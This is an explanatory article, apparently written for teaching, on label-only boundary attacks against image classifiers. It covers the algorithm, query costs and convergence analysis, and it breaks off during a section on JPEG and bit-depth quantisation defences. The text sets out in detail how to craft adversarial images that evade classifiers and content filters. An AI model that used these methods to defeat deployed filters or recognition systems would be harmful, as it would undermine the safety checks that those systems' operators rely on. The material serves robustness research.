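# Boundary attacks on image classifiers, input quantisation and low-frequency perturbations

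## Adversarial images and the attacker who sees only a label

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label for what is in it. An adversarial image is a picture altered to make the classifier return the wrong label, ideally so slightly that a person would not notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a standard object-recognition network, which can correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after slight changes to the pixel values. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such images. Researchers study these attacks partly because a doctored road sign or face could fool a system that somebody relies on, and partly because the errors show how differently networks and people process the same picture. The boundary attack, which Brendel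 and colleagues introduced, needs only the label that the classifier returns for each image the attacker submits.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, state the attacker's problem as a constrained minimisation. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original image, which $h$ correctly labels $y$, and $x'$ for the altered image. The attacker wants to solve

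$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq y,$$

where $D$ is some measure of how different the two images are. The constraint on its own is easy to meet. A field of random static will usually get some label other than "tiger cat", and so will a photograph of a bus. The difficulty is all in the minimisation, in finding an image that gets another label while lying very close to the original.

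In this literature, an image therefore counts as adversarial if it meets the constraint, however far it lies from the original. Brendel and colleagues point out that the classifier's answer for such an image may make perfect sense to a person. The boundary attack starts from an image of this sort and moves towards the original, and its success depends on how close it gets.

The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ in advance, so the constraint becomes $h(x') = y_{\text{adv}}$. This is usually harder. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, ran a range of attacks in both forms against the same networks. With 10,000 images submitted to the network Inception-v4, the widely used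 HopSkipJump attack ended on average nearly three times as far from the original when targeted as when untargeted.

### What the attacker can observe

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can observe of the classifier, which determines how the attacker carries out the minimisation. A gradient-based attack uses the network's internals to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel value. The attacker can then work out which way to push all the values at once. A score-based attack uses only the probabilities that the classifier reports for each class. If a small change to the image lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.91 to 0.90, the change was useful, and with enough such measurements the attacker can estimate the gradient.

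An attacker who sees only the classifier's label can train a substitute model on similar data and use the substitute's gradients to craft an adversarial image, which often fools the real classifier too. Such transfer-based attacks require the attacker to know a good deal about the training data or to have a ready-made model that resembles the target.

The remaining type is the decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack. The attacker submits an image and receives only the final label, without a score. A query is one submitted image and the label returned for it.

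Labels are a poor guide because they rarely change. Scores shift a little with every change to the image, but the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's output switches from one label to another. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason hard-label attacks have to confine their search to a narrow region around that boundary. Queries far from the boundary keep returning the same label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Within the narrow region, an untargeted attacker learns from each query only whether the image is adversarial.

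Brendel and colleagues counted the passes each attack made through ResNet-50, another standard network, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 forward passes (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients). Carlini and Wagner's attack, also gradient-based, needed 16,000 of each. The boundary attack used 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes. Its adversarial images were still about as close to the originals as those from the gradient-based attacks. On this network, they were closer than Carlini and Wagner's and slightly further away than DeepFool's. Labels therefore contain enough information to find very small perturbations, if the attacker can make enough queries.

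The usual argument for studying the label-only attacker is that real systems reveal little else. A face-recognition lock, for example, only opens or stays shut. Brendel and colleagues also mention autonomous cars and voice assistants as systems in which an outsider observes only the final decision. The argument is sound but sometimes overstated. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, qualifies it in two ways. First, an attacker who cannot query the classifier at all has even less information; a malware author, for instance, may be unable to test a program against the victim's filter before sending it. Second, commercial image services commonly return confidence scores for their few most likely labels, which Suya and colleagues consider the most likely situation for an attack on a deployed service. Clarifai,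 whose brand and celebrity recognisers Brendel and colleagues attacked, did return scores, but the researchers did not give them to their algorithm.

Label-only access is thus the hardest case for an attacker who can query the classifier. It matters in practice because any service that answers queries reveals at least a label, so withholding other outputs does not stop an attack that needs only labels.

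### Distance and the success threshold

Two measures of distance recur in the experiments. Suppose an image has $d$ pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per pixel value:

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (x'_i - x_i)^2 = \frac{L_2^2}{d}.$$

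For images of one size, MSE and L2 distance always rank perturbations in the same order. Networks trained on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this work, commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An MSE of 0.001 is then an L2 distance of √(0.001 × 150,528), or 12.27. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.032, which on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files is a typical change of about 8 grey levels in every value.

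Guo and colleagues, whose experiments on rounded inputs matter most for the boundary attack, count an untargeted attack as successful once the MSE falls below 0.001. Seven years later, Xu and colleagues still use the same threshold, written for images of any size as an L2 distance below √(0.001 × $d$).

The MSE threshold of 0.001 is still a convention. Brendel and colleagues ran the boundary attack to convergence on ResNet-50 and reached a median MSE of about 0.0000001, which is ten thousand times below the threshold and less than a tenth of a grey level per value. Their attacks on Clarifai mostly ended with an MSE between 0.001 and 0.01 and left slightly noticeable noise in some of the pictures. A perturbation therefore stops being easy to spot at an MSE of roughly 0.001. This makes the threshold a reasonable test of whether an attacker could pass off the altered image as the original, although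 the closest adversarial image can be much nearer to the original than the threshold requires.

MSE also does not depend on where the changes fall. Shifting every value by 8 grey levels gives the same MSE as shifting one value in a hundred by 80. Fine static and broad, smooth patches of colour can also have equal MSE, though they look nothing alike and may affect a network quite differently.

### The query budget

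A decision-based attack can always try another random change, so its result means little unless the number of queries is also reported. According to Suya and colleagues, rate limits, fees per query and the wish to avoid attention restrict how many queries a real attacker can make. Experimenters imitate these limits with a fixed query budget and report the distance reached when it runs out. Guo and colleagues allow 30,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks, while Xu and colleagues allow 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

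Published query counts for the boundary attack differ widely, mostly because they use different stopping points. The 1.2 million passes above ran the attack to convergence. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write that the attack needs over 100,000 queries to reliably find small perturbations, and that later attacks cut this by one to three orders of magnitude. In their own test on ResNet-50, however, the boundary attack needed a median of only 4,555 queries to reach an L2 distance of 10, slightly stricter than the usual threshold. The attack shrinks the perturbation most in its early stages, then uses a very large number of queries to make the last small improvements.

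Queries also differ in what they cost the attacker. Consider a filter that blocks indecent pictures. A query that the filter passes costs almost nothing, while one that it catches may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues propose to measure the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the queries that come back with the label the attacker is trying to escape, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is much larger than $c_0$. The boundary attack does badly by this measure. On ResNet-50, 84 per cent of its queries came back with the original label, against 54 per cent for HopSkipJump. A budget of 30,000 queries is therefore generous if it stands for an attack on a closely watched service. For testing how well a classifier holds up it is less obviously so, since the distance an attack reaches within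 its budget is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. A longer or cleverer search might find a closer one.

### The classifier as a pipeline

So far the classifier $h$ has been a single function. In a working system the network is one component among several, and something else usually handles the picture first: a routine that crops it to a square, resizes it, or compresses it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write the whole as a preprocessing function $t$ followed by a network $f$, so that

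$$h(x) = f(t(x)).$$

The attacker can query only the whole pipeline, not $f$ directly. Each query returns the network's label for the processed image $t(x')$, but the distance the attacker wants to keep small is between $x'$ and $x$, before any processing. Guo and colleagues attack only originals that the network still labels correctly after preprocessing, because otherwise the attack would get credit for mistakes that the preprocessing had caused.

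Preprocessing can greatly weaken an attack designed for the network $f$ alone. Sitawarin and colleagues report that a standard decision-based attack on an ImageNet classifier reached an average L2 distance of 3.7 when it queried the network directly. With one ordinary preprocessing step before the network, the same attack got no closer than 28.5 on average, more than seven times as far away. Extensive tuning of the attack's settings and longer runs did not close the gap.

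Some defences quantise the image, rounding it to a coarse grid before the network receives it, in the hope that a small perturbation will disappear. The usual examples are JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of grey levels. Rounding can also change the network's labels, which are the only information the boundary attack uses. By 2017, Brendel and colleagues had tried the attack against a different defence, defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients vanish. A simple gradient-based attack failed outright, but the boundary attack still found adversarial images. Their median MSE was about a sixth higher than on unprotected networks for handwritten digits and a little more than twice as high for small colour photographs, where it was minute to begin with. This gave some reason to think that a decision-based attack would also work against defences as simple as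 quantisation, although distillation works by hiding gradients, which the boundary attack never uses.

Brendel and colleagues expected attacks that use only labels to be much harder to stop with standard defences than attacks that use gradients or scores. Guo and colleagues then found that the boundary attack made no progress once the pipeline applied JPEG compression or rounded each pixel value to one of eight levels. The attack worked again when they drew its random noise from smooth, low-frequency patterns instead of independently for each pixel.

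## How the boundary attack works

The boundary attack starts from an image that is already adversarial, usually one very distant from the original, and takes a random walk towards the original without leaving the adversarial side of the decision boundary. Most attacks go in the opposite direction, starting at the original image and moving outwards until the label changes. Each step of the boundary attack is a guess that uses at least one query, and the attack discards the guesses that fail. Guo and colleagues point out that, because the walk stays on the adversarial side, the attacker can stop at any time and have an adversarial image.

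For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value of the starting image at random from the full range, and draw again if the classifier returns the original image's label. For a targeted attack, they start from any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class. Foolbox, the open-source library in which they published their code, by default blends the original image with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes, so the walk starts closer to the original image.

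The attack needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether an image is adversarial. The attacker decides what counts as adversarial, which could be any change of label or the original label dropping out of the classifier's top five.

### One iteration

In this section, $x$ is the original image, $z$ is the current image and $R$ is the Euclidean distance between them. Brendel and colleagues use $d$ for distance, so the number of pixel values, which was $d$ in the formulas for L2 distance and MSE, is $N$ from here on. One iteration goes as follows.

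1. The attack draws a random number for each pixel value, independently, from the standard normal distribution. Together the numbers make a noise image that looks like television static.
2. It rescales the noise to length $\delta R$ and adds it to the current image.
3. It projects the result onto the sphere of radius $R$ around the original image, which means sliding it straight towards the original until the distance is $R$ again. This completes the orthogonal step.
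4. It moves the image a further $\varepsilon R$ straight towards the original. This is the contraction step.
5. It submits the result to the classifier. If the image is adversarial, it becomes the new current image. If not, the attack keeps the old one and draws fresh noise.

Along the way, the attack clips any pixel value that has left the permitted range.

The attack needs both steps. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the line between the two images, so by Pythagoras, adding noise alone increases the distance to the original from $R$ to about $R\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Contraction alone would shorten the distance, but the image would soon reach the boundary and stay there. The orthogonal step can move the image to a point with a little room before the boundary, and the contraction step then uses that room to move it closer to the original.

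If clipping plays no part, the whole proposal fits in one line. Let $u$ be the unit vector that points from the original image to the current one, and $v$ a random unit vector at right angles to $u$. The attack then proposes

$$z' = x + (1-\varepsilon)\,R\,\frac{u + \delta v}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

ARES, another open-source collection of attacks, follows this geometry. Its code subtracts the part of the noise along $u$, rescales the rest and divides by $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Brendel and colleagues describe the projection without the subtraction, but the difference is negligible for images of this size because the part along $u$ is typically about 1/388 of the noise's length.

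The algorithm listing in their paper defines $d$ as the *squared* distance, but the step-size rules only make sense if $d$ is the plain distance. With the squared distance, the size of a step relative to $R$ would depend on whether pixel values run up to 1 or up to 255.

Brendel and colleagues present this procedure as a heuristic. They wanted to draw each perturbation from the most random distribution whose samples stay within the pixel range, have relative length $\delta$ and bring the image closer to the original by the fraction $\varepsilon$. Sampling from that distribution directly is difficult, so they draw Gaussian noise and correct it afterwards. They write that the attack's efficiency depends crucially on the noise distribution, and that they were surprised that such a simple one worked so well.

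### How the step sizes adapt

The attack adjusts $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ as it runs, so an attacker does not have to choose good values for them. In Foolbox, both start at 0.01, and the program multiplies or divides each by 1.5 depending on how often recent guesses succeeded.

To set $\delta$, the attack tests the orthogonal step before any contraction. If the boundary near the current image is almost flat and the image lies right next to it, about half of very small orthogonal steps should land on the adversarial side. If the share is much lower, the step is too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, and the attack reduces $\delta$. If the share is close to 50 per cent or higher, the attack increases $\delta$ to take longer steps. Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which optimise a function by building a simple local model of it and moving only as far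 as the model stays accurate.

When an orthogonal step succeeds, the attack adds the contraction and tests again. It reduces $\varepsilon$ if too few of these second tests succeed, and increases it if too many do.

Near the end of a run, $\varepsilon$ has to become very small because the sphere around the original image has shrunk until it only just touches the boundary. The current image is at the point of contact, so any move along the sphere or inwards leaves the adversarial side. The attack has converged when $\varepsilon$ has shrunk to zero, but Foolbox uses a threshold of $10^{-7}$ instead. Steps that small approach the precision limit of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documents an early version of the code that used 64-bit numbers by default for numerical stability.

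Convergence here means only that the attack has stopped making progress. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that this kind of random walk has no convergence guarantee. In practice the attack is fairly consistent. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on the same image, the runs ended at two different adversarial images, at similar distances from the original.

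A small query budget provides little data for this adaptation. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the success rates were so noisy that adapting to them did more harm than good. Its modified version of the attack instead shrinks both steps after repeated failures and restores them as soon as a guess succeeds.

### Why it takes so many queries

A short calculation, which does not come from Brendel and colleagues' paper, illustrates how the number of pixel values limits the attack.

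This explanation assumes that the decision boundary is flat near the current image and that the image lies exactly on it. The first assumption is common. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018), for example, treats the decision boundaries of modern deep networks as approximately flat locally. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the boundary's normal, which points straight into the adversarial region, and the line from the original image to the current one. If $\theta$ is zero, the current image is the nearest adversarial image on that boundary and the attack is finished. If $\theta$ is close to 90 degrees, the line runs almost along the boundary, and much closer adversarial images exist.

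For small steps, the proposal moves the image sideways by $\delta R$ and inwards by $(\delta^2/2 + \varepsilon)R$. The $\delta^2/2$ term arises because a sphere curves, so a sideways move along it also takes the image towards the original image's side. The important quantity is how far these moves take the image across the boundary.

- The inward part takes it $(\delta^2/2 + \varepsilon)\,R\cos\theta$ towards the wrong side.
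- The sideways part takes it $\delta R \sin\theta \cdot g/\sqrt{N}$ towards the adversarial side, where $g$ is very nearly a standard normal random number and may well be negative.

The factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ arises because a random unit vector in $N$ dimensions has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ along any direction fixed in advance. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe this as random directions concentrating near the equator. Random noise is a poor attack on its own for the same reason. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, if the boundary is not too curved, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes the label, which is a factor of 388 for an ImageNet picture.

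The proposal is adversarial if the sideways part at least makes up for the inward part:

$$\delta \sin\theta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{N}} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\delta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\cos\theta .$$

Dividing by $\delta\sin\theta/\sqrt{N}$ leaves $g$ alone on the left, and the probability of acceptance follows:

$$P(\text{accept}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\left(\frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)\sqrt{N}\,\cot\theta\right),$$

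where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

As expected, the formula gives an acceptance probability of one half when there is no contraction and $\delta$ is tiny, which is the benchmark that Brendel and colleagues use for the orthogonal step. As $\theta$ goes to zero, the cotangent grows without limit and the acceptance probability goes to zero, which marks convergence. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula has the same form as a result about evolution strategies, which are optimisers that mutate a candidate at random and keep the mutant if it is no worse. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) approximates the success probability of one mutation by $\Phi(-\bar\sigma/2)$, where $\bar\sigma$ is a suitably normalised step size. Here $\delta\sqrt{N}\cot\theta$ corresponds to $\bar\sigma$.

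For a given contraction $\varepsilon$, the attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes acceptance most likely, so the task is to minimise $\delta/2 + \varepsilon/\delta$. Setting the derivative, $1/2 - \varepsilon/\delta^2$, to zero gives

$$\delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}, \qquad P(\text{accept}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\varepsilon N}\,\cot\theta\right).$$

With a shorter orthogonal step, the image is too unlikely to reach a point with room for the contraction, and a longer step loses too much to the curve of the sphere. The starting values of 0.01 for both steps are far from this optimum, which for $\delta = 0.01$ would be an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00005. *Guessing Smart* instead uses $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, which are much closer, since the optimal $\delta$ for that $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.002} \approx 0.063$.

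Now fix the acceptance rate. If one guess in four is to succeed, the argument of $\Phi$ has to be 0.674, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.674^2\,\tan^2\theta}{2N}.$$

The largest contraction that the attack can use is therefore inversely proportional to the number of pixel values, $N$. For an ImageNet picture, $N$ = 150,528. If $\cot\theta$ = 0.5, the current image is 2.24 times as far from the original as the nearest adversarial image is, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.000006 and $\delta$ is about 0.0035. Since only a quarter of the guesses succeed, the average query brings the image closer by 0.00015 per cent. At that rate, halving the distance would take about 460,000 queries, and the rate falls as the image gets closer. Using a larger contraction and accepting only about 12 per cent of guesses, which is the best rate, makes progress 50 per cent faster but does not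 change the dependence on $N$.

The angle explains why the early stages go so much faster. If $R_{\min}$ is the distance from the original image to the flat boundary, then $\cos\theta = R_{\min}/R$, so that

$$\tan^2\theta = \left(\frac{R}{R_{\min}}\right)^2 - 1 .$$

Far from the original, this number is huge and the attack can make large contractions. It falls towards zero close to the minimum. Chen and colleagues ran the boundary attack on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and measured a median L2 distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries and 2.71 after 20,000. The distance therefore shrank by an average of about 0.016 per cent per query, a hundred times the rate in the worked example. Brendel and colleagues' converged runs on ResNet-50 ended at a median MSE of 0.0000001, or an L2 distance of about 0.12. If we take 0.12 as an estimate of $R_{\min}$, the attack in Chen and colleagues' experiment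 was about 260 times the minimum distance away after 5,000 queries and 22 times after 20,000. At 22 times, the formula gives a shrinkage of about 0.018 per cent per query, close to the measured average. At 260 times, it gives a far higher rate than anyone observed, but the optimal steps there are too large for the small-step approximation to hold.

Comparing ImageNet with a dataset of smaller pictures shows the effect of $N$. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so $N$ is only 3,072. After 20,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, Chen and colleagues' boundary attack had reached a median distance of 0.27. Brendel and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 converged at about 0.13, though on a different network. So 20,000 queries brought the attack to roughly twice its final distance on CIFAR-10, but left it at more than twenty times its final distance on ImageNet.

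These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. An accepted image usually ends up slightly inside the adversarial region, so the next guess is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Separate tests of the orthogonal step add queries that the formula leaves out. Real boundaries also curve. The dependence on $N$ has better support, since it appears in related algorithms that have been rigorously analysed. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) studies a random search that uses only whether each new point is better than the last. For convex quadratic functions, it proves upper and lower bounds on the progress per step that are both of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the dimension.

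Foolbox stops the attack when $\varepsilon$ reaches one ten-millionth. If a quarter of the guesses still succeed at that point, the formula implies that an adversarial ImageNet picture is about 3 per cent further from the original than the closest point on a flat boundary. Continuing would take a great many queries and bring the picture only slightly closer to the original.

The boundary attack needs many queries in large part because it discards rejected guesses, although each carries some information about where the boundary lies. Chen and colleagues' attack, HopSkipJump, uses both successful and failed guesses to estimate the boundary's normal, and after 5,000 queries it was closer to the original images than the boundary attack was after 20,000. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested learning the noise distribution from past successes and failures. *Towards Consistent and Efficient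 Decision-based Attacks* takes a similar approach, using a variant of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that reshapes its noise based on which mutations did well.

### The original experiments

Brendel and colleagues tested how close the attack would get to the original image if it had all the queries it needed. They compared it with three gradient-based attacks on five networks. One network classified MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and another classified CIFAR-10. The other three were the ImageNet networks VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The researchers used 1,000 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 images from ImageNet.

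Two of the three rival attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, refine their result by computing gradients many times. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each iteration and steps towards the nearest class boundary, while Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long numerical optimisation. The third, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and looks for the shortest step in that direction that changes the label. The table gives the median MSE of the adversarial images each attack found.

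| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

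Although the boundary attack uses no gradients or scores, it beat FGSM on every network, by a factor of between 3 and 15. It also beat either DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack on every network, and both on CIFAR-10. Bethge Lab's *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a later summary from the same group, reports that its median perturbation was within a factor of two of the best attack's in every case. The widest gap was on MNIST, where its MSE was 0.0036 against 0.0022, which is an L2 distance 28 per cent greater.

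The attack was also allowed an almost unlimited number of queries. It took 1.2 million forward passes on ResNet-50 to converge, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likewise states that the attack may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find good adversarial images.

In the targeted comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations than the boundary attack on all three networks tested. The boundary attack's MSE was 10 per cent higher on CIFAR-10, 35 per cent higher on MNIST and 1.7 times as large on VGG-19, where Brendel and colleagues picked the target class at random. Its targeted perturbations on VGG-19 were also 34 times as large, in MSE, as its untargeted ones, but still far too small to notice. In one run, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, a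 person would have seen only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on two of Clarifai's image models without knowing how the models worked. One recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The researchers picked a handful of pictures in which the brand or face was clear, cropped them to a square, resized them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai labelled them correctly. An image counted as adversarial if Clarifai's most confident answer was a different name or if it returned no name. For some pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the final perturbations were as small as those on the ImageNet networks. Most ended with far larger perturbations, and the researchers concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack than a network like VGG-19. They could not tell whether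 the models were more robust or something in front of them had interfered with the attack.

### The claim about simple defences

Brendel and colleagues write in their abstract that decision-based attacks "are more robust to simple defences than gradient- or score-based attacks". Later in the paper they say only that these attacks may be more robust. They name three kinds of defence: gradient masking, which hides or flattens the gradients; randomness inside the classifier; and robust training, which prepares a network for adversarial images.

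The only one of these that they tested by experiment was gradient masking, in the form of defensive distillation. The method rests on a temperature $T$, a number by which the network divides its raw class scores $s_i$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a first network at a high temperature $T$, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature, and then runs the second network at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes the inputs to the softmax $T$ times as large, which pushes the probabilities very close to 0 or 1 and makes the usual gradients vanish. This reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then showed that the same attacks regained almost all of their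 original success rate when they used the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which is largest. The change of temperature at the end therefore leaves every label unchanged and does not hinder an attack that uses only labels. This is why the boundary attack still worked on the distilled networks. The rise in its median MSE on CIFAR-10 amounts to a 50 per cent increase in L2 distance, perhaps more than Brendel and colleagues' phrase "fairly similar" suggests.

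This argument works well for defences that hide gradients without changing the labels, but not much beyond them. A randomised classifier can return different labels for the same image, and the boundary attack decides whether to keep an image after a single query, so it could keep one that the classifier would normally label correctly. Robust training can move the decision boundary so that the nearest adversarial image is further away, and no attack can reduce that distance. The experiments cover neither case, and the Clarifai results cannot settle them, because nobody outside the company knew which defences were in place.

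Quantised inputs were not among the defences tested either. When Guo and colleagues studied the question, they wrote that neither JPEG compression nor bit-depth reduction had yet proved vulnerable to an attack that could only query the classifier. Unlike distillation, these transformations change which images get which label. This matters to the boundary attack because its step-size rules rely on the boundary between labels being nearly flat at close range.

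## Quantising transformations: fewer grey levels, JPEG and eight-bit rounding

Quantising transformations differ in what they round and how coarsely. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. JPEG compression rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Almost every image on a computer has also been rounded much more finely, because ordinary files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

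### Cells and jumps

All of these build on one operation, which rounds a number $v$ to the nearest multiple of a quantisation step $\Delta$:

$$Q_\Delta(v) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{v}{\Delta}\right).$$

The output stays constant while $v$ moves between $(k-\tfrac12)\Delta$ and $(k+\tfrac12)\Delta$, for any whole number $k$. When $v$ passes one of these midpoints, the output jumps by a full step. A quantising transformation $t$ does this to a whole image:

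$$t(x) = T^{-1}\big(Q(Tx)\big).$$

Here $T$ is a reversible change of coordinates, and $Q$ rounds each coordinate with its own step. For bit-depth reduction, $T$ leaves the image unchanged and all steps are equal. For JPEG, $T$ converts the colours and computes the strengths of the wave patterns, and the steps differ from pattern to pattern.

A cell is a set of images that $t$ maps to the same output. Under bit-depth reduction, a cell is an $N$-dimensional box, with one dimension for each pixel value and sides of length $\Delta$ (or half that at the ends of the range). The network receives only $t(x)$, so every image in a cell gets the same label, and the label can change only at a wall between two cells.

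It would be easy to conclude that rounding erases any change smaller than a step, but this holds only for values that start well away from a midpoint. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel value by $a$, which is less than $\Delta$, and the original value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell. With probability $1 - a/\Delta$ the rounded value stays the same, and with probability $a/\Delta$ it jumps by $\Delta$. The average change is therefore

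$$\frac{a}{\Delta} \cdot \Delta = a,$$

exactly what it was before rounding. Rounding has only gathered the change into fewer, larger jumps, and the mean squared change has gone up from $a^2$ to $a\Delta$. To erase a perturbation reliably, the defender needs original values that cluster near the middle of their cells or, at the ends of the range, near black and white. Handwritten digits meet this condition, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The pixel values of an ordinary photograph do not.

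### Fewer grey levels

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the usual recipe for reducing an image to $b$ bits per pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, they multiply each by $2^b - 1$, round to the nearest whole number and divide by $2^b - 1$ again:

$$t(v) = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^b - 1)\,v\big)}{2^b - 1}.$$

This leaves $2^b$ levels, including pure black and pure white, with a quantisation step of $1/(2^b-1)$. At 3 bits, the eight levels are one seventh of the range apart, or about 36 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Values from 92 to 127 all become 109.3, while 128 becomes 145.7. An attacker can therefore change a pixel from 92 to 127 without affecting the network's input, but adding one more grey level raises that input by about 36.

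If the original values are spread evenly over the range, the mean squared error between an image and its rounded version is $\Delta^2/12$.

| Bits per value | Levels | Step, in grey levels | MSE of the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 255 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 0.00037 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 0.000087 |
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 0.0000013 |

At 3 bits, the defence itself changes the image by more than the MSE threshold of 0.001 for a successful attack. This change does not count towards the attacker's distance, but the network has to recognise the image despite it.

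### JPEG on one block

JPEG also rounds, but the size of its rounding steps depends on how fine a pattern is. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) divides the compression into four stages, and decompression adds a fifth.

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel (luminance) and two colour channels (chrominance).
2. It stores the colour channels at a lower resolution, since people see fine detail in colour poorly.
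3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes the block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns.
4. It divides each of the 64 coefficients by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. This is the quantisation.
5. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same table entries, adds up the cosine patterns, adds 128, converts back to red, green and blue, and rounds every value to a whole number from 0 to 255.

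For a block with pixel values $p_{ij}$, the coefficient of the pattern with vertical frequency $u$ and horizontal frequency $v$, both from 0 to 7, is

$$F_{uv} = \frac{C_u C_v}{4} \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} (p_{ij} - 128)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where $C_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and all the other $C$s are 1. The first coefficient, $F_{00}$, is eight times the block's average brightness, measured from 128. Low values of $u$ and $v$ describe gentle gradients across the block, and high values describe stripes and checks that alternate from one pixel to the next.

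The JPEG standard includes an example table for luminance, which most encoders use. Its entries run from 10 to 121, with 16 for the block average. A quality setting scales the table, and at quality 75 the widely used encoder of the Independent JPEG Group roughly halves it. These are the resulting quantisation steps, with the block average at the top left and the finest pattern at the bottom right:

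| | v = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
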